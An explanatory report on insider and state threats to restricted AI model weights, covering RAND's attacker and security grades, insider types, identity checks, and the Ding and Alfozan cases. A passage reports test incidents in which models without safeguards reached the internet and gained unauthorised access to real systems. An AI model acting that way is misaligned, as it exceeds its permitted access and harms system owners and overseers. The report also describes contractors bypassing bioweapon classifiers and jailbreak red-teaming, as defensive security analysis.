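# Insider and nation-state threats to restricted AI model weights, and what identity checks do about them

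## What is being protected, and from whom

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. The model's abilities depend on them, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Companies that build the most capable models therefore keep the weights secret. For some models, they also limit who may send requests. Approved people and organisations use these restricted models over a network, while the weights stay on machines that the company or its cloud provider controls.

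The attackers range from amateur hackers to the intelligence services of foreign states. Some are insiders, meaning employees or contractors who misuse access the company gave them. As one defence, the company checks whether a new engineer, a hired tester or a customer is who they claim to be. These identity checks help against only some of the attackers.

### What a thief gets

A study of weight security by RAND (2024), a US research organisation, drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It treats the weights as most worth guarding because they are the product of all of a model's expensive inputs, namely computing power, data and unpublished improvements in method. The study cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

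A thief skips all of that, but besides the weights needs computing power to run the model and the architecture, which is the layout the weights fit into. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Companies find the architecture harder to protect than the weights, since many engineers need to know it and one of them could leak it from memory. An attacker might also work it out from the structure of the stolen file.

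Nobody can recall a stolen copy of model weights, and the company cannot disable a file on someone else's computer. The theft may also leave nothing missing, because the original stays where it was. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

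Theft also removes the safeguards. Some are refusals trained into the model, which anyone with the weights can weaken through further training. Others are separate from the weights. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, relies heavily on classifiers, separate AI systems that examine requests and stop the main model from answering dangerous ones. These run on the provider's side, and a thief has no reason to install them. Anthropic also keeps 30 days of traffic from its most capable models, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests, but a stolen copy sends no traffic back to the company.

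The weights of a leading model are easier to protect because they fill terabytes, so moving them takes time and gives monitoring software a chance to detect the transfer. Most uses of a model don't require anyone to read the weights, so a company can keep them behind interfaces that answer requests without releasing the file. But customers expect the model to be available at all hours, so the company can't keep the weights offline while selling access to it.

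### Theft, misuse and distillation

Discussions of AI security often run together three harms that call for different defences.

An attacker who steals the weights has the model file itself. An identity check matters here only if the thief needs to be granted access, through a job, a contract or some other means, or works through a person who already has it. A hacker who breaks in from abroad doesn't apply for access, so the check is never made. Many of the attackers in RAND's five grades, which range from amateurs to the priority operations of the most capable states, would break in this way.

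An attacker can misuse a model through an account without taking the weights. The attacker signs up, or takes over another person's login, and asks the model for help with something harmful, such as breaking into a network. The company can still see the requests and close the account. Identity checks help most directly with this kind of misuse, because they tie an account to a person and make it harder for someone the company has banned to return under a new name. They don't stop an attacker from using a stolen login, because the real owner passed the check before the theft.

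It is unclear how often the strongest models are misused. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, all of them on the company's less capable model lines, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. This is mildly reassuring, but Fable was generally available for less than three of those nine months, having been released in June, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

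Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. It copies abilities without access to the weights, but it requires a great many answers, most of which may look harmless individually. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities in this way, to train competing models in authoritarian countries. It is concerned that somebody could then release models nearly as capable as Claude without adequate safeguards. Distillers work through accounts, so an identity check can make it harder to open hundreds of them, but the check can't reveal what a verified customer does with the answers.

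An incident from the spring of 2026 shows why misuse of a model needs to be distinguished from theft of its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, the password-like code that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, a restricted model. They could reach Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights. The contractors already had some authorised access, and Anthropic could end the misuse by closing the route they had used, which would not have stopped them if they had copied the weights.

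### One model, two kinds of access

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report for a June release, describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model with the same weights. Fable 5 is open to the public. Mythos 5 runs without some of the safeguards, and Anthropic at first offered it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme it had begun in April for organisations that defend critical software.

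Classifiers check each request to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and signs of distillation. If one of them triggers, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards for any kind of request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such tricks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch.

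Only a set of filters and a list of approved users, then, separate the public product from the restricted one. A thief who took the weights behind Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5, so the public version's weights need the same protection as the restricted version's.

Access also comes in degrees. Anthropic planned a programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards from Fable 5 but keep the cybersecurity ones. In August it went further and began building Mythos 5 into security products that run the model in the background and return only a particular result, such as a list of suggested patches. It did so because, as it reasoned in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the greatest risk comes from direct access, where a malicious user can steer the model. Customers of these products cannot ask the model for a working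 attack. The company therefore does not have to judge their honesty, and the product's design partly substitutes for screening.

Anthropic kept this arrangement for later models. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, again describes a single underlying model, with verification programmes through which organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Three weeks later the company opened Mythos 5.2 to public-sector security teams in the United States, on a part of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work. Account owners and administrators apply on behalf of their teams, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026). The people who use the model may therefore never have filled in a form themselves, and the applicant may not be one of them.

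### Who gets access, and who checks them

Customers are one of four groups. Employees have the most access to the weights, but their access varies. Many use unreleased models in their work, and a smaller number run the systems that process the weights.

Contractors include the crowd workers Anthropic engages through outside platforms. Its system card lists their tasks as choosing between answers, evaluating safety and adversarial testing, which means trying to make the model misbehave. The commitments that follow cover fair pay and safe working conditions but do not mention identity.

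Outside evaluators test models before or after release, and they often need the safeguards off, because a filter that blocks every dangerous request also hides what the model could do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes four incidents in such tests. In three, models running without cybersecurity safeguards reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in an outside firm's test environment, then gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In the fourth, the AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there. No impostor was involved, so stricter identity checks on the testers would not have prevented any of these incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners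 must meet before they run pre-release models without safeguards. Cloud companies are also partners, and because they host the models, some of their staff look after machines that process the weights.

Customers may get access to a restricted model through a reseller. In its developer documentation, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic told organisations that wanted Mythos 5 to contact their account team at Anthropic, Amazon Web Services or Google Cloud.

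| Group | What they can reach | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Internal models for many; systems that process the weights for some | The developer, as employer |
| Contractors | The models and tasks assigned to them, sometimes with safeguards off; normally no weights | Mostly the vendor or platform that engages them |
| Outside evaluators and partners | Pre-release or restricted models, often with safeguards off; cloud hosts also run machines that process the weights | The developer approves the organisation, which chooses its own staff |
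| Customers | A model's answers: general models for anyone who signs up, restricted ones after approval | The developer, sometimes with a cloud company; an account owner may then admit a team |

The developer does all the checking itself only for employees. For everyone else, it depends to some degree on how carefully another organisation chooses people.

### Three questions a check may answer

A company that screens any of these people may want to know who the person is, whether they are entitled to the access, and whether they can be trusted with it. Each question requires different evidence, and answering one well does little to answer the others.

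Identity is the best-defined of the three. In its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency NIST describes the purpose of identity proofing as making sure, to a stated level of confidence, that applicants are who they claim to be. It grades the strictness of the process from 1 to 3. At the highest grade, the applicant meets a trained agent at a supervised site and gives at least one biometric, such as a fingerprint or facial image. NIST explicitly excludes decisions about whether someone is suitable for a service or entitled to it, which an organisation may make later.

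A person's entitlement to access depends on their job, their contract or their employer's approved status, and sometimes on citizenship or export law. The evidence for it is kept in personnel files and customer agreements, and it goes out of date. An engineer who changed teams last month is the same person and just as trustworthy, but she is no longer entitled to access the servers she used to run.

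Trust is a judgement about what somebody will do. Governments have the longest practice in making that judgement, which they call vetting. The US government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet* (PV is personnel vetting) lists the qualities its investigators look for: good conduct, integrity, sound judgment, loyalty and reliability. It also sorts sensitive posts by the damage the holder could do, from "significant or serious" up to "inestimable". Later RAND work on federal personnel distinguishes between deciding whether someone's character and conduct fit them for government service (a suitability determination) and deciding whether they can be trusted with classified information (a security clearance).

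Suppose an engineer called Peter Hallam applies to an AI company for a job on the team that keeps its models running. Two years ago, a foreign intelligence officer paid off his debts, and Hallam has agreed to copy whatever he can reach. He does not tell the company this. His passport is genuine, his face matches the photograph, and the official records agree with both. His degree and past employers are also real, so he passes the identity and background checks without lying. The company hires him and gives him access to systems that process the weights, because his work requires it.

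No improvement in the identity check would catch him. If the company moved from the lowest grade of assurance to the highest, added a fingerprint and compared more databases, it would only be more certain that he is Peter Hallam. The relevant facts are in his finances and contacts, which an identity check doesn't cover.

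## How state attackers could reach the weights

Paying off an engineer's debts, as in Hallam's case, is one of dozens of ways an intelligence service might reach model weights. Many of the others don't require an engineer's help, so how much an identity check can do against a state depends on which routes are open to it and how hard each one is.

RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, which explained why the weights are worth guarding, is the usual starting point. Its scales for attackers and defences are now widely used. Anthropic uses them in its security recommendations, and RAND researchers have since applied them to research secrets.

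### Five grades of attacker

RAND grades single operations, rather than countries or gangs, by the people, time and money behind them. It calls this operational capacity (OC).

| Grade | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
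| OC3 | Criminal syndicates and industrial spies; also insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, in standard operations | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | Up to $1 billion |

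The same government can appear in both of the last two rows. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations. An AI company could therefore face an OC4 operation, with a hundred specialists working for a year, without being any government's top priority.

The budgets also understate what states can do. A state can reuse hacking tools it already owns at little cost, and it has advantages that criminals can't buy, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications.

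Insiders are an awkward fit for OC3 because a disgruntled researcher has login access but no team or million-dollar budget. RAND grouped them with crime syndicates because a robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. An insider who works for a foreign state belongs higher on the scale. Each grade includes the capacities of those below it, so an OC4 operation can combine an employee's access with an agency's planning and technical help.

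RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) match the five grades. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop an OC3 operation. The SL4 definition requires a system to stop only "most" standard state operations. The SL5 definition is weaker still, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority state operations.

Each level adds to the measures of the one below. SL1 is ordinary good practice, including multifactor logins and access logs. At SL2, the company keeps weights only on servers, guards the data centres and brings in outsiders to test its defences. SL2 doesn't include measures to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 addresses insiders by cutting the number of people authorised to access the weights and requiring the rest to use software that makes copying difficult. Designers of an SL3 system must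 assume that the attacker already has some unexpected access. RAND offers these lists as benchmarks to adapt and doesn't claim that a company that implements every measure is secure.

### Which attacks need a person

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or techniques that could help someone steal weights, in nine categories. RAND included a technique if its researchers found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that had never become public. A real theft would normally combine several techniques.

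Five of the categories, with 19 vectors between them, can work without anyone inside the company:

- running unauthorised code by exploiting software flaws (4 vectors);
- breaking the access control system itself (4);
- going round the main defences, for instance through a configuration mistake or a less protected copy (3);
- attacks specific to AI, such as flaws in machine-learning software (5);
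- unusual access to data or networks, including wiretaps and side channels, which are physical traces such as the radio emissions of a machine at work (3).

In two of the three kinds of supply chain attack, the attacker tampers with equipment or code that the company later installs, so nobody at the company has to cooperate or even make a mistake. The third goes through a vendor who holds the company's information, and the vendor's staff can be bribed.

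That leaves 16 vectors in three categories: compromised credentials (4), unauthorised physical access (7) and human intelligence (5), which means obtaining secrets through people. Some of these, such as password guessing, armed break-ins and military takeover, still involve nobody whose identity documents a company could usefully check.

RAND's experts scored each attack route from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker. A score of 1 means a single operation has at most a 20% chance of success, and each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. The table gives the scores for the main human routes, followed by three technical routes for comparison.

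| Route | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Planted employee ("candidate placement") | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Leverage over the organisation | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Access the organisation itself approves | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Use of exposed credentials | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 3 | 3 | 4 |
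| *Finding and using an unknown software flaw* | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| *Tampering with code the company builds on* | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| *Side channels* | 1 | 2 | 3 |

"Success" in these scores means that the attack brings the thief closer to the weights, and it may be only one step of many. The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with SL1 defences, so they probably overstate the chances against a leading AI developer. But each score covers only one attempt by one attacker. If each attempt independently had a 20% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about two-thirds of the time.

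The scores for human routes are also among the least certain. RAND reports that its experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but gave widely differing answers on human intelligence, physical access and supply chains. They agreed more about weak attackers than about states. They also agreed about insiders, but only on the general point that the risk is significant and deserves a lot of effort.

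With those cautions, I think two comparisons in the table are reliable enough to use, because they depend on the order of the routes, not the exact figures. For an ordinary state operation, bribing or blackmailing someone already at the company looks more feasible than getting a new person hired, and several routes that need no accomplice look more feasible than either.

Identity checks help against only some of the routes that involve a person. They can expose a planted employee who applies under a false name, but not one who, like Hallam, applies under his own. They don't stop bribery or extortion, which work on staff the company has already identified correctly. A fresh check can help against social engineering, for example when a caller claims to be an employee who has lost a login. Checks on customers can also hinder distillation, which RAND counts among the AI-specific attacks. Identity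 checks do nothing against software flaws, tampered code or side channels.

The mix of threats changes for secrets that a person can remember. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the RAND framework to the unpublished techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. They consulted 20 experts around a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and identified 44 attack vectors, most of them from the earlier list. The additions include former employees and elicitation, which means drawing a secret out of someone in conversation.

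The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated routes through people as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs, whereas the 2024 panel had given amateurs almost no chance of bribing anyone. Much of the difference comes from what is being stolen. Terabytes of weights have to leave through a network or on a device, but an engineer can accidentally reveal a training method in conversation. A thief still needs computing power and skilled staff to use the method, which a large state has. For the top two levels of protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel, and they doubt that companies could manage all of this without government help.

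### What Anthropic says it can withstand

Anthropic has been unusually explicit about the attackers it does not expect to stop. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes the protections it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which cover its more capable models. They aim to protect the weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Anthropic puts three groups outside that aim:

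- state programmes that specifically target the company, whether through new kinds of attack or by compromising an insider;
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, able to build attacks on software flaws that nobody else knows about;
- sophisticated insiders, whom it defines as insiders with lasting access to systems that process model weights, or the ability to request temporary access.

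The company says that stopping such attackers would take more investment in security than it has made so far. In RAND's terms, its protections cover most of OC3 but not all of it, because RAND's example of an OC3 insider is a senior member of the research team. Hallam would fall outside the protections both as a state's recruit and as an engineer on the systems that process the weights.

The exclusion means that Anthropic won't claim its safeguards are enough to stop such people. The company still requires a second employee to approve access to the weights and limits how fast data can leave sensitive networks, and both measures hinder a spy.

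Six months later, the same attackers remained out of scope, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's second report. The commentary adds that, according to Anthropic, no frontier AI developer currently meets the higher bar. Anthropic has no obvious way to inspect the defences of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and a company that falls short has some interest in saying that everyone does. Still, the claim is plausible, since RAND names American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

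Outsiders can't easily judge how far short Anthropic falls, either. The August report lists ten security controls, and the company redacted its caveats on six of them without identifying which six.

Anthropic also expects theft to become harder to prevent, and the commentary on the August report gives three reasons. New computing centres open at providers with uneven security. AI helps attackers improve faster than defenders do. And as Anthropic closes off other ways of extracting a model's abilities, through tighter customer verification and defences against distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

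Stricter identity checks on customers could lead a state to shift some effort from getting accounts to stealing weights, although nobody has measured whether this happens. That possibility is an argument against the checks, but it applies to few attackers. A small group that can't get past a sign-up check is unlikely to be able to steal terabytes from a guarded network. A state may be able to get past the check and also steal the weights.

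### The level it recommends

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets out what the whole industry would need to keep catastrophic risks low. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, it recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4. It recommends about the same for models that could automate the work of large research teams, and adds that even malicious insiders with the most access should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The controls would have to apply to everyone, including the chief executive.

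This recommendation has a gap. For models that automate research, Anthropic wants a strong argument that even teams backed by top-tier states could not cause catastrophic harm by stealing the weights. But SL4 is RAND's level for standard state operations. RAND reserves SL5 for OC5 operations, the kind a state might mount against a model that could speed up weapons development or AI research.

Anthropic won't commit to the recommendations on its own. It argues that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do, and that if careful ones stopped to build defences, the least careful would set the pace of development. This argument has some force for theft, because a state that wants a leading model can steal one from whichever company has the weakest security. One company at SL4 therefore does little to protect the world if its rivals have comparable models at SL2. The argument is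 weaker when one company is clearly ahead, because a state then can't get a comparable model elsewhere.

The timetable is also tight. In the October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements to broadly harden its internal systems by 1 July 2027.

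One of the more ambitious ideas is to run the most sensitive work on isolated networks, with no outside connection. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted this was feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security practices, mostly to find out how much these practices would reduce productivity, and planned to start running models in isolated environments soon. It had not put the same effort into physical security. Isolation would close many of the routes that don't involve a person, but people would still have to work inside the network, and RAND's experts gave a top-priority state operation a 60–80% chance of getting digital access even to an isolated network.

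### The quarrel over cloud providers

There has already been a public dispute over whom Anthropic counts as an insider. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), Anthropic committed to withstand corporate espionage teams. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a company's weights are at most as secure as the computing providers that host them. It interprets the commitment as covering espionage teams at those providers, argues that Anthropic is unlikely to withstand them, and concludes that Anthropic is probably in breach of its policy.

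Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied briefly that the policy update of 14 May 2025 had addressed the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders. The critic's best interpretation was that Anthropic counts employees of its computing providers as insiders, and the providers' executives as sophisticated insiders.

On that reading, the company kept its promise, but the promise covered less than many readers would have supposed. The February report still lists corporate espionage among the threats Anthropic protects against. So a cloud company's spies would be in scope if they broke in as any other rival's might, but not if they used their own executives' authority over the machines.

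How much this matters depends on whether a cloud company would ever try. One participant in the discussion put the chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft had a team capable of it at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would think the attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. These are guesses, and the second is low because a large American company would have so much to lose. A foreign intelligence service has less to lose and could recruit a technician at the cloud provider. The provider would have hired and checked that technician, and the AI company may never have heard of them.

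### What is known of actual thefts

There is little public evidence about the theft of model weights. The Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND counted became known because the models became publicly available, and RAND attributes neither leak to a state. A state that copied weights for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

In a position paper on open-weight models, Anthropic quotes Vice President Vance's warning in Paris that "authoritarian regimes have stolen and used AI" for military and intelligence purposes. The quotation doesn't mention weights and could equally refer to source code, trade secrets or distillation, so it is poor evidence that a state has taken a leading model's weights.

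The lack of a confirmed case of a state stealing model weights is poor evidence that it hasn't happened. According to RAND, most advanced hacking groups stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A count of known cases will therefore understate what states do, most of all for the most capable states.

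If most thefts of model weights stay secret, the lack of public reports is only weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that some state has copied a leading model's weights, and believes that one such theft in ten would have become public by now. Having heard of none, she should lower her estimate only to about 18%. If she believed that eight in ten would have become public, she should lower it to about 5%. RAND's interviews suggest that the true rate is closer to one in ten than to eight in ten.

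The companies' own logs would be better evidence, since moving terabytes of data should leave traces, but incomplete logs can miss a theft. Anthropic aims to have complete, central records of its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for signs of theft and suspicious behaviour by insiders. Until those records exist, the company may be unable to rule out an undetected theft.

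## Insiders: how they arise and what the known cases show

RAND's experts thought that an ordinary state operation would find it easier to bribe or blackmail someone already inside a company than to get a new person hired. An identity check at hiring could catch a planted employee, because he is already working for the state. But even a perfect check would find nothing on an employee who takes a bribe three years later, because he has nothing to hide when he is hired.

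### Six kinds of insider

A company can end up with an insider in at least six ways. The table covers only identity checks and leaves out vetting, such as searches of criminal and credit records and questions about foreign contacts.

| Kind of insider | How they arise | What an identity check at hiring could reveal | What it could not reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor | Gets the job under a false or borrowed name | A forged document, a face that doesn't match it, or records that disagree | A real person who passes the check and then lets someone else do the job |
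| Planted agent | Applies under their real name, on a state's instructions | Their true name, which vetting can then work from | The instructions, or any payment for following them |
| Recruit | Agrees to help a state or a rival after joining | Their true name | The recruitment, which hasn't happened yet |
| Coerced employee | Gives in to threats, for instance against family abroad | Their true name, and often their nationality | The threat, or whether they have relatives someone could threaten |
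| Self-motivated insider | Acts from grievance, money or conviction | Their true name | The motive, which may take years to form |
| Careless employee | Breaks a rule or falls for a trick, meaning no harm | Their true name | Their habits at work |

An identity check works on impostors because they lie about who they are, and a company can compare their claims with documents, faces and records. North Korean workers, for example, have taken remote technology jobs under false names. The other five kinds of insider don't lie about their identity.

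Peter Hallam, the hypothetical engineer who took a foreign officer's money before he applied, is a planted agent. A state has good reason to send such agents under their real names. Hallam's degree is real and his old colleagues remember him, whereas an agent with a fake career would have to defend it for as long as he stayed.

Insiders who are recruited are harder to screen out at hiring, because the access they have in the job is often what attracts the recruiter. In December 2014, for example, Ahmad Abouammo, who managed media partnerships at Twitter, met a senior Saudi official in London. Courthouse News reported that prosecutors told the jury the official wanted to discuss an anonymous account that criticised the royal family, and that Abouammo went home with a luxury watch. His job let him see users' personal information. The jury convicted him, and the Justice Department's *Former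 Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison* describes his role in passing on data that could identify and locate users. He was a dual US and Lebanese citizen working under his own name, and an identity check at hiring could not have revealed a meeting that had not yet taken place.

Unlike other insiders, coerced employees may be acting unwillingly. A company might learn an engineer's nationality from her passport, but nationality is a poor guide to whether her parents live within reach of a foreign security service, and it doesn't show whether anyone has visited them. She may also be threatened only after she gains access worth exploiting. Her best way out is to tell her employer, which she is more likely to do if she expects help rather than dismissal.

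Self-motivated insiders start without an outside party, though some look for a buyer later. An engineer may want to start a company with his employer's designs, resent a lost promotion, or believe that model weights ought to be public. Other insiders are careless. An employee may copy weights to a less protected machine to finish a job faster, or give a login to a convincing caller. Screening at hiring does almost nothing to prevent this carelessness.

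These kinds overlap, and a person can move between them. Someone who starts out stealing for himself can end up working for a government that learns what he has.

Knowing an employee's real identity is useful even if the employee turns out to be disloyal. If the name is false, the employer vets someone who doesn't exist, or the wrong person. Logs are more useful when each account belongs to a known person, and the police can find a suspect more easily when the employer knows who he is.

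### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and software engineer who joined Google in May 2019, committed the best-documented theft from an AI developer by an employee, though it did not involve weights. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023.

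The pages described the machinery on which Google trains and runs large models. They covered:

- the design of its Tensor Processing Units, the chips Google makes for AI, and of its systems built on graphics processors;
- the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer;
- a custom network card for moving data quickly inside those supercomputers.

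The two thousand pages Ding took probably fit in less than a gigabyte, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model's weights, so an alarm set to detect the transfer of a model could easily have missed all of them.

Meanwhile, around June 2022, he was discussing becoming chief technology officer at a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was founding his own AI company in China and acting as its chief executive while still employed by Google. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also described himself to investors as one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. In November 2023 he pitched the company at an event in Beijing run by the investment firm MiraclePlus, according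 to The Wire China (2026), whose reporter attended the trial. The following month, less than two weeks before he resigned from Google, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

The March 2024 indictment alleged that Ding concealed his conduct in two ways. He copied text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which made the transfers harder for Google's systems to recognise. While Ding was in China in December 2023, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his Google building, so the records showed him at work in the United States.

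The badge trick is the closest thing in the case to an impersonation. It worked because the machine checked the badge and not the person carrying it, so it would have worked even if Google had verified Ding's identity to the highest standard. A face check at the entrance might have exposed the trick, but it would have revealed only that he was away.

According to the indictment, Google noticed some new uploads in early December 2023 and questioned Ding, who said he had wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He did not mention the earlier uploads. At the end of the month, Google learned of his public pitch in Beijing. It cut off his network access, searched the logs of his activity and found what he had taken since 2022. Camera footage then revealed the misuse of his badge. Google had held the logs that proved the theft all along, but it did not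 search them fully until it learned of the pitch, about a year and a half after the first upload.

Federal agents arrested Ding in Newark, California, on four counts of trade secret theft (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). Prosecutors later expanded the case to seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Ding pleaded not guilty. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

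On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out half of that verdict, the seven espionage convictions, but upheld the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

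On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him, as Hess (2026) described in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

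After the August ruling, Ding is better described as a self-motivated insider who wanted to be a founder. The Justice Department's earlier announcement of the verdict presents him as stealing on behalf of China's government. He did apply for a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai and wrote that he would help China reach the international level in computing power, but the judge didn't think this proved the crime of espionage.

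Nobody alleged that Ding used a false identity. The court papers also call him Leon Ding, but many Chinese engineers in California use an English first name. Google knew who he was when it hired him, three years before he took anything. A federal judge called the theft feeble, yet it went on for eleven months without Google stopping it, which is a worrying sign of what a careful thief with professional help could have done.

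### The hidden recorder at OpenAI

The second case, against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, is still before the courts. He is presumed innocent, and what follows are allegations except where noted.

The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) dates Alfozan's employment at the company from July 2025. On 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, behind the television in a meeting room for executives. It was attached to one of the set's USB ports. OpenAI determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Leaders used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with government. Alfozan had no authority to enter it or join those meetings.

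*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes the preparation alleged in the FBI's affidavit. About six weeks beforehand, Alfozan allegedly asked an AI assistant inside OpenAI which meeting rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met. Between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to design a continuous recorder with live listening and an encrypted memory card. The FBI attributes those requests to Alfozan, and the complaint does not charge his wife. The device was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a card slot.

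The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the office placed Alfozan near it on ten days in September, including for more than four hours on the afternoon of the 28th. After the discovery, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and on 5 October it filmed him looking behind the television. The same day, security staff searched a bag he had left in a printer room and found his wallet, his identity card and a second recording board. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

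It isn't known whether the recorder ever captured a conversation. OpenAI copied the memory card but couldn't recover or decrypt any file on it. OpenAI and the Justice Department describe the contents as encrypted, but the affidavit says only that they may have been.

OpenAI fired Alfozan. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) quotes the company's statement that it had, at that time, "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. This is reassuring about the weights, but it is the company's own account, given four days after the arrest while the FBI was still investigating. By late November, prosecutors had also alleged that he uploaded files to the online storage service Dropbox and photographed confidential files, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded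 meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. Neither allegation mentions weights, so OpenAI's statement may still be correct.

A microphone is more useful for stealing secrets that people can explain aloud, such as a training method or a plan, than for stealing model weights.

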